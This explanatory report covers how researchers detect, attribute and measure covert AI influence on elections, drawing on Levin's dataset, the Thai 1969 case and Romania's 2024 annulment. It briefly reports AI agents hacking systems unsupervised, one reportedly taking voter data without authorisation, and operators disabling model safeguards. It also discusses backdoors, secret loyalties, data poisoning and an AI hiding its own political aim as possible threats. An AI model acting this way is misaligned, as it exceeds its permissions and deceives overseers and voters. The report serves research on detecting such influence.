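# Detecting and measuring covert AI influence on elections and public opinion

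## What counts as covert AI influence on an election or on public opinion?

Covert influence is an attempt to change a political outcome when the people affected cannot see the act, who is behind it, or its political purpose. The outcome may be an election result or public opinion on an issue such as a tariff or a war. Governments, parties and hired firms used forged letters and front organisations for this long before computers existed. An AI system can do some of the work, such as writing posts or running fake accounts, or it can influence people directly, as when a voter asks a chatbot about a candidate and gets a one-sided answer.

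Existing definitions cover only part of covert AI influence. The political scientist Dov Levin reserves the term "partisan electoral intervention" for a deliberate, costly act by a foreign state to help or hurt one side in another country's election, which excludes companies and domestic campaigns. OpenAI's report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses a wider definition that covers deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". This definition still requires an actor with intentions, and AI influence sometimes has none behind it.

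Much political activity involves AI without being covert AI influence. *AI Is Now Running a Super PAC* (Griffiths, 2026) describes a New Hampshire political committee that planned to use AI to promote third-party Senate candidates and so draw votes away from Republicans. The tactic is sly, but the committee's purpose is public. Campaign spending by people who want to influence the rules for AI doesn't count either. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that two rival groups put more than $50 million into nearly 50 races in 2026, with ads that mostly avoided the subject of AI.

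The US midterm elections of November 2026 made this a practical question. Political advertisers had spent a reported $137 million or more on ads containing AI-generated material (Bohrnsen, *Building a fully automated political ads agency*, 2026), and 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the election (Pew, cited in Bode and Groome, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, 2026). A research studio pressed two AI models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT picked the Democrat in 97%, according to a TechCrunch article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. These figures do not measure whether AI changed anyone's vote.

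### Three kinds of AI influence

The best-documented kind is secret campaigning by people who use AI tools. In a case OpenAI described in August 2026, users very likely based in Russia had ChatGPT write social media posts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community in Israel whose "sovereignty index" flattered Russia. They told the chatbot to remove any linguistic trace of Russian. The institute's own articles did not come from OpenAI's models, and 34 of the 36 that the company sampled were copies of work published elsewhere. The operators hid their nationality and their purpose from readers.

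Covert influence operations can deceive their own employees and the editors who publish their articles, as well as readers. A Russian operation in Latin America ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. A separate Iranian campaign fooled editors at about a dozen outlets into publishing nearly 100 articles by seven invented journalists.

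Some of these operations now need very few people. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used hundreds of AI agents, which are programs that operate software and complete tasks on their own. The agents opened the fake accounts, wrote the posts and coordinated them. This is still covert campaigning by people rather than an AI acting politically on its own account, because people chose the aim and, in most cases, switched off the safeguards that would normally have stopped the models.

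Another kind of influence comes from an AI product whose own answers are slanted, meaning they systematically favour one political side. The answers look like information, and the user can't see that they are slanted or why. The slant has at least three possible sources.

One possible source of covert influence is the model's owner. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) recounts that Elon Musk publicly announced he would "fix" particular outputs of Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, because he disagreed with them, and that its tone then shifted quickly. The same paper cites reports of governments, including those of Vietnam, Russia and Iran, trying to develop models aligned with their own political agendas. Musk's change is hard to call covert because he announced it, but someone who asks Grok about abortion a year later may well never have heard of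 the announcement.

Covert influence can also come from tampering. On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an unauthorised change to the chatbot's prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February. The company has since published the prompts. If xAI's account is right, the change was hidden from the company as well as from users. Users noticed within hours because the tampering was so crude.

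Subtler forms of covert influence are so far mostly potential threats. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists backdoors, which are behaviours that stay dormant until a particular input triggers them, and secret loyalties, where a model secretly serves one party's interests. Before the midterms, the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that outsiders might corrupt the material models draw on, which it calls "algorithmic poisoning". Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* (2026) raises the same risk.

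The remaining source is accident. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) describes a Politico magazine article in which two news researchers found leading chatbots citing partisan websites and presenting those sites' talking points as neutral news summaries. The chatbot's maker need not have had a political purpose, though the websites may have had one.

Finally, an AI system could pursue a political aim of its own and hide that aim from everybody, including the company that built it. No confirmed case had come to light by late 2026, but the concern is reasonable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who ranked "dangerous capabilities" among the most severe AI risks. That category includes persuasion and political strategy, and the harm can come from malicious people,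 system failure or "misaligned" AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. But that figure also covers weapons design, hacking and several other abilities, so it is weak evidence about elections in particular.

AI agents have already hacked systems without human supervision, as PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) describes. Charles's *This Rogue AI Agent Helped Itself to Georgia’s Election Data* (2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, reports that one accessed Georgia voter data without authorisation. Even if that report is accurate, neither taking voter data nor acting unsupervised shows that an agent had a political goal, such as changing votes. An investigator would need separate evidence of that goal.

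### What an investigator has to show

Whatever the kind of influence, a full case has five steps.

1. Something happened: somebody made the posts or changed the prompt, or the product really does lean.
2. Someone in particular did it. Investigators call this attribution, and they state it with a level of confidence, such as "likely".
3. It reached people. Exposure means how many people could have seen the message or used the system, and how often.
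4. It changed those people: what they believed, whom they voted for, or whether they voted at all.
5. It changed the collective result, such as who won or where majority opinion stood.

In an invented town, Harwick, 10,000 people vote for mayor and a candidate named Ortiz loses by 5,150 votes to 4,850. In the week before the vote, sixty accounts falsely claimed that she planned to close the hospital. An AI company finds in its logs that one customer generated all the posts, and investigators trace his payments to a consultant on her rival's payroll, who confesses. They also find from platform records that a post appeared on the screens of 4,000 of the town's voters. The act, the culprit and the exposure are all proved, but nobody has evidence that any voter changed sides. If researchers later established that the posts turned 80 of Ortiz's voters to her rival, that would prove an effect on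 people. The posts still would not have decided the election, because Ortiz would have needed 151 voters back to win.

The evidence in real cases is similarly incomplete, often stopping at an early stage. The Atlantic reported tests in which chatbots produced realistic photos of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, according to Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026). The tests show that the tools can produce such images, but not that anyone has used them this way. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) goes further by documenting actual posts by users who posed as Americans and complained about data centres and tariffs. OpenAI judged that the users likely worked from China. But most of the posts drew little or no engagement, and the company found no sign that the operation had shifted opinion.

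Operators' claims of success are poor evidence that a campaign worked. Russian operatives who used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors sometimes took credit for events they had not caused, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). One operation they described does seem to have had a consequence. They said they had tricked schools in Peru into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A local outlet confirmed one such event, and a Polish news report about it prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. This shows that one politician reacted, but it is much harder to determine whether any Pole thought worse of Ukraine afterwards.

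### How to measure a change that nobody can see

The last two steps depend on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the influence. The effect is the difference between the counterfactual and what did happen. In Harwick, Ortiz got 4,850 votes and would have got 4,930 without the posts, so the effect was a loss of 80 votes. Nobody can hold the election again without the posts, so researchers have to find a substitute for the result they can't observe.

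With a chatbot, researchers can sometimes come close to observing the counterfactual. Just before the midterms, Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users put the same political questions to their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. The answers with memory off approximate what the same person would have read if ChatGPT had less information about them. ChatGPT's answers vary even when the question and settings stay the same, so the researchers asked twice in each setting to separate the effect of memory from that ordinary variation. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports preliminary results in which memory moved answers slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary). The comparison estimates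 how memory changed the answers, but not what users then did with them.

Comparing people who saw a message with people who did not often gives a badly wrong estimate of the message's effect. In Harwick, 30% of the voters who saw the hospital posts chose Ortiz, against 61% of those who did not see them. Nearly all of that gap existed before the posts. The accounts had posted in neighbourhood groups full of people already angry with Ortiz about parking, and a poll a month earlier had put her support in those groups at 32%. This is selection bias, where the people exposed to a message already differ from everyone else. It can also affect a whole field if researchers only study the operations that somebody caught.

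A natural experiment avoids this problem because chance or an outside decision determines who is exposed. Suppose a phone mast had failed that week and cut off half the streets in Harwick, and those streets had always voted like the rest. If Ortiz then won 49.5% of the vote where the posts couldn't arrive and 47.5% where they could, a fair first estimate is that the posts lowered Ortiz's share by two percentage points. That estimate depends on the two halves being otherwise alike.

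The two-point difference might still be due to chance. If the figures came from a survey of 1,000 voters in each half, the 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data, would run from roughly six points against Ortiz to two points in her favour. (The "95%" means that if researchers repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value.) Such a survey would not show whether the posts hurt her, helped her or did nothing.

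An interval that includes zero can still rule out a large effect. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared politicians' biographies on Wikipedia with those on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. They asked whether Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent money got a bigger push to the right than Republicans in similar races without it. On their scale the extra push was 0.016, with an interval from −0.039 to 0.072. Because the interval includes zero, they had no evidence of favouritism, though a small favour remains possible. A large one is ruled out because the top of the interval is only half the rightward shift that other Republicans' biographies show anyway.

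### Why an unintended slant is hard to place

Accidental slant isn't covert influence under the definition, because no one is attempting to influence anyone. Yet it may reach far more people than the sixty fake accounts in Harwick. *DeliberationBench* (2026) distinguishes the worry that AI will tilt the balance of political support in an undemocratic way from the worry that it will deceive people or bypass their reasoning. A sincere-looking answer that leans slightly to one side, repeated to millions, could tilt the balance of support without anyone deceiving them.

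Such a slant can arise in ordinary training. Developers have people rank a model's answers, the people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and the model learns to agree with its users. Developers then add written rules, hidden instructions and filters, most of which outsiders never see. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, shows how this makes it hard to tell whether a slant was intended. He had scripted users with different political identities ask two releases of Grok about abortion. When the February release took a position, it agreed with both liberals and conservatives. The July release still agreed with conservatives but no longer with liberals. Timoneda writes that outsiders cannot observe whether xAI intended this change or whether it was a side effect of other training decisions. The change matches Musk's public statements, which suggests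 intent but falls well short of establishing it.

It can also be unclear which side a slant helps. If ChatGPT's memory nudges Democrats and Republicans each towards their own party, many people's views may shift slightly without changing the election result. A slant also has to be measured against a baseline, and *AI Integrity* points out that people hold incompatible views of what balanced political representation would be, so there is no agreed neutral answer to compare against. Koch and Posztos measured Grokipedia against Wikipedia, which is a sensible choice, but their result shows only how the two encyclopedias differ.

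An accidental bias can also become deliberate. Suppose a company discovers that its chatbot favors one side, finds this convenient and tells no one. From then on, the bias serves a purpose that the company is hiding. The chatbot's answers would not change, so an outsider who studied only the answers could not detect the shift from accident to intent.

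## How do researchers establish that a secret intervention took place?

Political scientists who study secret foreign meddling in elections face much the same problem as an outsider who can see only a chatbot's answers, because public events seldom reveal who arranged them or why. The problem eases over time when governments are involved, since officials write down their reasons and some of the files eventually become public. Dov Levin used such files to build PEIG (Partisan Electoral Intervention by the Great Powers), a dataset of American and Soviet or Russian interventions in other countries' elections. His criteria for including a case are explicit enough for others to apply to new cases, including those involving AI.

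### Levin's coding rules

*Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin, 2016) specifies what counts as a deliberate, costly act by a foreign state to help or hurt one side. The act can be open or secret. The cost can fall on the intervener or on the target country, and the risk of a significant cost is enough. Levin looks only at national elections that decide who holds executive power.

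In practice, he counts an act only if it meets two criteria. The foreign government must have done it to help or hurt one side, and must clearly have given up or risked something significant by doing so. The loss can be immediate, such as the money for a candidate's campaign. It can also be a future risk, since a government that publicly threatens voters loses prestige if they ignore it, and one that secretly pays a party damages relations if somebody finds out.

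Acts that pass Levin's test include campaign money, campaign training for one side only, secretly spread scandals about a rival, specific public threats or promises, and foreign aid suddenly given or withdrawn before the vote. The first question excludes ordinary election monitoring and aid that helps a country hold a fair election. The second excludes photographs with a world leader and praise for a candidate without a threat or promise. Levin also leaves out private citizens acting on their own account, such as an American consultant hired by a foreign candidate, but counts an organisation funded mostly by one government if it helps only one side.

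He codes an intervention as covert if every significant act either was secret or had a connection to the election that the average voter didn't know about. Even a highly visible act, such as building a new road, could meet this test if the average voter didn't know that a foreign government had paid for it to win votes for the incumbent.

In a radio interview carried by WLRN (2016), Levin said his dataset counts only direct attempts to influence an election. It therefore leaves out covert coups, such as those the United States backed in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. He agreed that including them would raise the total.

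To find candidate cases, Levin began with two existing lists of alleged American operations, one by a critic of US foreign policy and one by a former CIA agent. He considered both lists biased and parts of them unreliable, so he used them only as leads. He then searched congressional reports, memoirs, histories and diplomatic records, and for open interventions the archives of three newspapers. A covert case got in only if he had at least one of four kinds of evidence:

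1. an official admission by the intervening government;
2. government documents from an archive, or reliable research based on them;
3. testimony from a reliable former official who took part in the intervention or witnessed it;
4. an account by journalists known for very good reporting and good sources inside the intervening government.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the intervener's side, although the former official may have served the target country. Neither a losing candidate's accusation nor a surprising election result is enough to establish that a secret intervention took place.

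### The Thai election of 1969

Levin illustrates the rules with Thailand's parliamentary election of 10 February 1969. The main source is a *Memorandum Prepared for the 303 Committee*, the small group of senior US officials that approved covert operations. The State Department's Office of the Historian published the memorandum.

According to the memo, the US ambassador in Bangkok received a request in June 1965 for secret American help with a coming election. That autumn, the committee approved funding for a party that Thai government leaders would form. Thailand's new constitution then stalled, which delayed the election. The Thais raised the matter again in 1968, and the payments ran from 31 August that year to 4 February 1969, six days before the vote.

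The act was meant to help one side, since the memo describes the aim as building a political apparatus "under the present pro-U.S. leadership" and keeping that leadership in place. The cost is slightly less certain because the published memo omits the dollar amounts. Levin writes that the party received millions of dollars, and explains in a note that the exact sum is still classified but was clearly significant from the context. Readers can check the purpose and dates in the memo, but they have to rely partly on Levin's judgement for the size of the payment.

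Levin also had to check separately whether the intervention had stayed secret. American planners had estimated that only about six Thai officials would need to know. Press coverage from before the election and later histories both indicated that the Thai public had not found out. In a second American record, also published by the Office of the Historian, an official asks whether the new ambassador knew that the committee had authorised support for political parties. The case therefore rests on archival documents, the second kind of evidence, and Levin coded it as a covert US intervention.

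The documents do not show that the money won any votes. The memo recommended that a report to the committee relate the result to the money "if possible". The party won 75 of 219 seats, the most of any party but short of a majority, according to a footnote to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in Thailand to the Department of State* (1969). The telegram also shows that the embassy was careful to protect the secret. It had held back official congratulations after the vote, partly because people abroad might have taken them as a sign of American influence.

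The evidence took decades to come out. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the volume containing the memo is dated November 2006, more than 37 years after the election, although a 1991 law requires publication within 30 years. Reviewers withheld 19 other documents in full. A researcher applying Levin's rules in 1990 would have had to exclude Thailand unless a witness had talked.

Archives also contain plans that were never carried out. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1967) shows that in March 1967 the same committee debated a covert proposal for the coming Greek election. One absent member telephoned to oppose it unless the others felt overwhelmingly that the United States must take part. New Books Network's *Dov H. Levin, "Meddling in the Ballot Box"* lists Greece in 1967 among three elections in which, according to Levin's book, the United States decided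 not to intervene. A leaked copy of the proposal alone might have been mistaken for proof of an intervention.

### Why two powers, and why the first version stops at 2000

Levin limited the dataset to two countries because he could get reasonably complete secret records only for them. On the Soviet side, he relied mainly on the Mitrokhin Archive. Vasili Mitrokhin, an archivist at the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, spent 12 years summarising its secret files and then smuggled his notes to the West. On the American side, two congressional inquiries into the CIA, the Church and Pike Committees, had exposed many operations, and the US government had declassified many more of its files than other democratic powers had. Nothing similar existed for China, France or Britain.

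An election with no intervention recorded in PEIG may still have had one by a third country. Levin thinks, for example, that Iran probably intervened in Iraq's 2010 election and that Venezuela intervened in several Latin American elections.

Levin ended the first version of his dataset in 2000, sixteen years before he published it, to give evidence about recent operations time to emerge. Such evidence is still slow to appear. US intelligence agencies finished an assessment of foreign meddling in the 2024 presidential election in 2025, but it was still classified in September 2026. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) therefore relies on anonymous sources, who said that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump and that the agencies had found no successful interference. A strict coder would hesitate to use even this report, because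 Levin's fourth kind of evidence requires journalists with sources inside the intervening government, whereas these sources knew the findings of the target country's agencies.

False accusations were common in the period Levin studied. In West Germany's 1953 election, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer knowingly and falsely accused some Social Democrats of taking East German money, while he himself had open American help. Levin guarded against such accusations by requiring evidence. When he still had doubts about a case, he consulted country experts and read the diplomatic files during two long visits to the US National Archives.

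Politicians still make accusations that a coder could not accept on their own. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, President Trump alleged in a televised address in July 2026 that China had sought to influence the 2020 election, but he gave no evidence that anyone had disrupted an election. The charge could be true, since an influence attempt need not disrupt anything, but an accusation by the target country's president isn't one of the four kinds of evidence.

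Strict rules keep out false cases but also exclude some real ones. Levin tried to reduce these omissions by searching harder where they seemed likely. Whenever he confirmed that one superpower had intervened in an election, he made a special effort to check whether the other had too. He still expected to have missed some cases and asked readers to report them.

### What the dataset shows, and what it missed

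Levin found 117 interventions between 1946 and 2000, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. The two powers backed opposite sides in seven elections, and four interventions were in elections that weren't competitive by his criteria. The interventions therefore affected 106 of the 937 competitive elections in the period, or 11.3%. By other counts that Levin cites, the two powers carried out only 53 significant military interventions in the same years.

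He coded 75 of the 117 interventions (64.1%) as covert, and about ten of the 42 open ones also had secret parts. These figures include only the cases that came to light. Secret interventions are surely harder to discover than open ones, so the true covert share was higher.

*Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin, 2025) extends the dataset to 2014 and rechecks the earlier years for undetected or unconfirmed cases. The new version covers 25.5% more years and has 37.4% more cases, or about 44 additional interventions, for a total of roughly 160. In the Ralph Bunche Institute's interview *Inside Jobs*, Levin confirmed that the updated rate is one election in eight.

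The number of the 44 that took place before 2001 would show how much the first search missed, but Levin's summary figures do not separate them from the newer cases. The first version averaged about 2.1 interventions a year. At that pace, the 14 added years would supply roughly 30 cases, leaving about 14 older ones. The real number of older cases could well be lower. In the HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* (2024), Levin said that meddling had become somewhat more common because more countries now hold competitive elections, so the newer years may account for more than 30. It could also be higher if those years had fewer interventions than average. Even 14 would mean that the first version, after years of archival work, had missed at least a tenth of the cases, not counting any that are still secret.

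### Starting from a sample of elections

In *Actors, Policies, Strategies* (2019), the economist Johannes Bubeck and the political scientist Nikolay Marinov first drew a sample of about 10% of all elections since the Second World War and then looked for outside involvement in each one. Levin, by contrast, started by looking for interventions and then placed them among all elections.

A later article on elections from 1945 to 2012, *Why Do States Intervene in the Elections of Others?* (Bubeck, Jäger and colleagues, 2020), describes the procedure in more detail. For each country, the researchers randomly picked one Cold War election and one post-Cold War election. Before looking at what happened, they fixed a list of outsiders with a possible stake in the result: great and regional powers, former colonial rulers, immediate neighbours and regional organisations. The lists averaged eight names.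 Research assistants then searched news databases, books and journals for what each outsider had done before the vote.

Every outsider got two scores. The candidate score runs from +1 for supporting the government to −1 for supporting the opposition, with zero for no support. The process score runs from +1 for strengthening the election, such as by sending credible monitors, to −1 for weakening it, such as by praising a plainly corrupt vote. Half points mark mixed evidence. In Uruguay's 2004 election, Brazil scored −1 for candidates and zero for process because it backed the opposition but did not interfere with the rules. In El Salvador in 2006, the United States scored zero for candidates and +1 for process, and a case with those scores would not be included in PEIG.

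Distinguishing support for a candidate from support for a clean election matters because outside powers often provide both. In *Process or Candidate*, Bubeck and Marinov (2017) argue that a power that cares about the candidates' policies will always put some resources into one candidate, even if it also supports a clean election.

Bubeck and Marinov found interventions in one in three elections, while Levin found them in one in nine. The two figures are compatible because the researchers counted different things. Bubeck and Marinov consider more outsiders and include acts that affect the election process. They also count public endorsements, the most frequent kind of candidate intervention in the 2020 data at 32%, while Levin excludes endorsements that come without a threat or promise. Any claim about how common AI influence is will also depend on definitions.

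Their data are easier to check than most because the team saved the source text for each decision and highlighted the passage that justified it. They also tested whether a computer program could learn from the highlighted passages to tell friendly from unfriendly attitudes towards a foreign power. The program matched the human coders up to 80% of the time, which suggests that they coded attitudes fairly consistently, but the test did not cover the interventions.

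The sample reduces selection bias because the researchers chose elections without regard to whether a scandal occurred. It also includes cases where somebody looked for involvement and found none. But the assistants worked from published sources, so a payment like the Thai one would be recorded as a zero if no source had reported it. Levin makes the same point about newspaper searches, which is why he went to the archives.

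### Which rules survive for AI?

Most of the AI cases known by late 2026 would not qualify for PEIG. The users in Russia who had ChatGPT promote the "International Burke Institute" were praising Russia, not backing a side in a particular election. The China-linked posts about American data centres and tariffs concerned policy. According to xAI, Grok brought up "white genocide" because of an unauthorised edit to the company's own chatbot. Grok and GPT made one-sided picks in the midterm races, but nobody has shown that anyone intended them.

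To cover AI, researchers must first widen the rule about who can be an intervener to also include companies, hired firms and individuals. *Introducing the Online Political Influence Efforts dataset* (Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt, 2023) took a step in this direction by coding covert social media campaigns by states and ruling parties. Levin's treatment of private consultants suggests how to divide responsibility between an AI company and its customers. The customer is the actor if they order fake posts from a general-purpose chatbot, but the company is the actor if it secretly changes the chatbot to favour a party. When nobody knows who caused a slant, the coder should leave the entry for the actor blank rather than assign it to the company by default.

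Levin's question about intent works well when people run the operation. The evidence can be better than in his historical cases, because an instruction to a chatbot records in writing what the user wanted. For example, the promoters of the Burke Institute told ChatGPT to remove any trace of Russian, which is hard to explain innocently.

Slanted answers need different treatment because intent may be absent or impossible to prove. Researchers could score the direction of the answers on a scale like Bubeck and Marinov's, which runs from one side to the other, and separately record intent as shown, unknown or absent. They could then count slanted systems without accusing anyone, and reserve the term "covert influence" for cases where they had shown intent.

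The rule doesn't help if a model pursued a political aim of its own, because all four kinds of evidence depend on people who knew about the plan, and there might be no such people.

Levin's rule that an intervention must be costly is the hardest to keep for AI cases. The rule separates serious acts from talk, which makes sense for governments because subsidies are expensive and interference can damage relations. But sixty fake accounts now cost very little to run, and adding a line to a chatbot's hidden instructions costs practically nothing. Some AI cases would still meet the rule because of the potential cost, since a company that tilts its product may lose customers if they find out, but an anonymous person has no reputation to lose.

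It would be better to require a completed act, meaning that somebody opened the accounts, published the posts or changed the instructions. Requiring a minimum audience as well would exclude failed attempts, and the remaining cases would make AI influence look more effective than it is. Coders should instead record exposure as a feature of each case. The dataset would then contain many trivial operations, which is tolerable if each operation counts as one case regardless of how many posts it produced.

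Levin judges secrecy by whether the average voter knew of the act and its connection to the election. This rule needs almost no change to apply to AI, and it even helps classify the changes to Grok that Elon Musk announced publicly. A survey could establish what voters knew.

The sampling method also applies here. A team could choose elections at random a year in advance, list the chatbots, foreign states and domestic groups that might be involved in each, and check them all by the same procedure. The public now hears mainly about operations that a company or reporter happened to catch and decided to publish. Nobody can say whether such operations are common without a sample that includes elections where none were found.

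### What could take the place of the archive?

An AI company's records are the closest equivalent to the 303 Committee's files. Logs can show what a customer asked for, when, and what the model wrote. To explain why a product is slanted, an investigator would want earlier versions of its hidden instructions, its training material, and the messages in which staff approved changes. Such evidence can come out much faster than government files. OpenAI published its account of the Burke Institute operation in 2026, while the subject was still current, whereas the Thai memo took 37 years to come out.

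Company evidence is also weaker because a company that reports on its customers' operations can leave things out without telling anyone. The law behind the American diplomatic series requires editors to indicate every deletion, so a reader of the Thai memo can see that two whole paragraphs are missing. When the question is whether a company's own product is slanted, the company providing the evidence is also the one that may be responsible.

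Admissions need similar care. A government usually has little to gain by confessing that it meddled in an election, but xAI's admission that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation also cleared the company of ordering the change. A coder could accept the admission as evidence that the instructions were changed and still leave open who changed them and why.

Witnesses may become scarcer because AI agents can now do the work of many employees. But in the Ralph Bunche Institute interview, Levin called most electoral interventions "inside jobs", because foreign powers need a local party's knowledge of its own voters and therefore plan the operation with it. This means people in both countries can later talk about it. Levin also argued that AI makes fake news easier to produce but doesn't help interveners learn which fake news changes votes. If he is right, serious interveners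 will still need local partners, some of whom will write memoirs or speak to reporters.

Researchers can also collect evidence from a public chatbot directly, since anyone can question it and keep the answers. Thai voters in 1969 had no such way to inspect the American payments. Researchers have to collect the answers while the model is still available, because companies keep changing their models and withdrawing old ones. A dated collection of questions and answers, held by someone independent of the company, could show when a slant appeared and whether it changed before an election. It would not reveal who ordered the change, but investigators could compare it with internal records if these ever came out.

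An operation run on a model that anyone can download may leave even less evidence. The operators can use their own computers, so no AI company holds the logs, and if they work alone, there may be no witnesses either. Investigators would have only the posts and accounts, if they found them. Under Levin's standard, the case should stay out of a list of proven interventions. But the election should be recorded as "unknown" rather than zero, because a zero would mean that someone was able to detect an intervention and found none.

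## How do investigators work out who was responsible?

Investigators usually have to say who was responsible for an online operation while it is running or soon afterwards, without any document in which the culprit explains the plan. There may also be more than one culprit. In Harwick, the invented town where sixty fake accounts attacked a candidate for mayor, investigators traced a customer's account to a consultant, and then to the rival who employed him. Evidence that identifies one person in such a chain may not identify the next.

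### What each kind of evidence can prove

A social media company can see the internet address, device and phone number behind each account. If one phone logs in to forty accounts that claim to be forty people, a single operator very probably controls them all. These traces are useful for linking accounts but much less useful for identifying who is responsible, because operators rent servers and phone numbers abroad, and a firm in one country may work for a client in another.

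Investigators can link accounts by their behaviour even when operators have hidden the technical traces. Dormant accounts that all become active on the same day, or accounts that post identical sentences within minutes of each other, are probably coordinated. But real supporters also coordinate, for example when a campaign sends its volunteers a text to copy, so investigators can't use this evidence to distinguish fake supporters from organised real ones.

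Investigators also look at content and context, meaning what the messages say, whom they help and which earlier operations they resemble. These clues narrow the list of suspects, but several parties may want the same outcome and anyone can copy a method. AI has also weakened one of the better clues, the language mistakes of foreign writers.

Tracing payments can lead investigators to a named person, as it did in Harwick, but the person who paid may not be the one who chose the message. Secret intelligence, such as an intercepted order or a source inside the operation, is often the only evidence that identifies who made the decision, though outsiders usually can't check it.

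Since the evidence is rarely complete, careful investigators say how sure they are. US intelligence analysts follow a written standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, that distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable a claim is, with "likely" meaning 55–80% and "very likely" 80–95%. Confidence, which can be high, moderate or low, describes the quality of the sources and reasoning. An analyst might think a claim very likely but have low confidence because all the evidence came from one informant. OpenAI used "very likely" for the Russian location of the Burke Institute's promoters and "likely" for the Chinese location of the users who complained about data centres, but the company may not attach the same percentages to these words.

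### Romania's twelve days

Romania annulled its 2024 presidential election twelve days after the first round. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had polled below 1% at the start of November, won that round on 24 November with 22.94% of the vote. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), a blog on constitutional law, on 4 December the president declassified intelligence that his security council had seen the week before, and the court received complaints the next day. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the court unanimously annulled the whole election (Constitutional Court of Romania, 2024).

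The main evidence came from the Romanian Intelligence Service, the country's domestic intelligence agency. Its *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) described a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that promoted Georgescu and became very active two weeks before the vote. A channel on the messaging app Telegram carried instructions on which videos, hashtags and emoji to post, and how to alter clips so that TikTok would treat them as new.

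This is good evidence of coordination, but it is little evidence of who was behind it. The service found no shared internet addresses among the accounts and treated this as part of the operators' method, but 25,000 real people would also have separate addresses. A trace helps an investigator choose between two explanations only if it is more probable under one of them. If a careful operator and a crowd of real supporters would each leave no shared addresses nine times in ten, finding none does not change the odds between them.

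Some of the TikTok data that the service quoted suggested that real supporters were involved. TikTok found 1,183 accounts that used one campaign hashtag in all their videos. It judged that 76 of them existed only to promote Georgescu and linked the rest to real people posting voluntarily. The Telegram channel had 1,088 subscribers on election day and 5,005 a week later, so most of the later subscribers joined after the vote.

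The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) covers more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems. The service admitted that it had no "clear data on the attacker", but concluded from the scale and methods that the attacker worked like a state-sponsored one. According to Spotmedia's *Conflict between SRI and STS regarding the cybersecurity of elections*, Romania's telecommunications service, which ran part of those systems, then issued a statement that effectively contradicted the presidency's account. Note No. 2 also mentions three parties in the TikTok campaign: a state actor that "allegedly" coordinated it, a very good digital marketing company, and coordinated volunteers, to whom TikTok believed the accounts belonged. All three could have been involved, but the note has no evidence connecting them.

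Two other agencies argued from context. The Foreign Intelligence Service, in *Analysis of national security risks* (2024), described Russia's record of meddling and its hostility to Romania. That establishes a motive, but the service gave no specific evidence of who ran the TikTok campaign. The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs's *Information Note* reported that more than 100 influencers had taken money to describe an ideal president under the hashtag "balance and verticality", mostly without knowing whom they were helping, and that commenters then named Georgescu. The ministry called this "identical" to a Russian campaign in Ukraine. It also wrote that it had not identified artificial amplification on TikTok before election day, which is hard to reconcile with the intelligence service's view that the network had been fully active since 11 November.

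The Polish research institute OSW noted in *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024) that the documents pointed indirectly to Russia without naming it as the state behind the TikTok campaign. The Digital Forensic Research Lab was even more cautious in *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024), reporting only what it could verify about the online campaign and leaving Russia's role to further analysis.

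### What came out after the ruling

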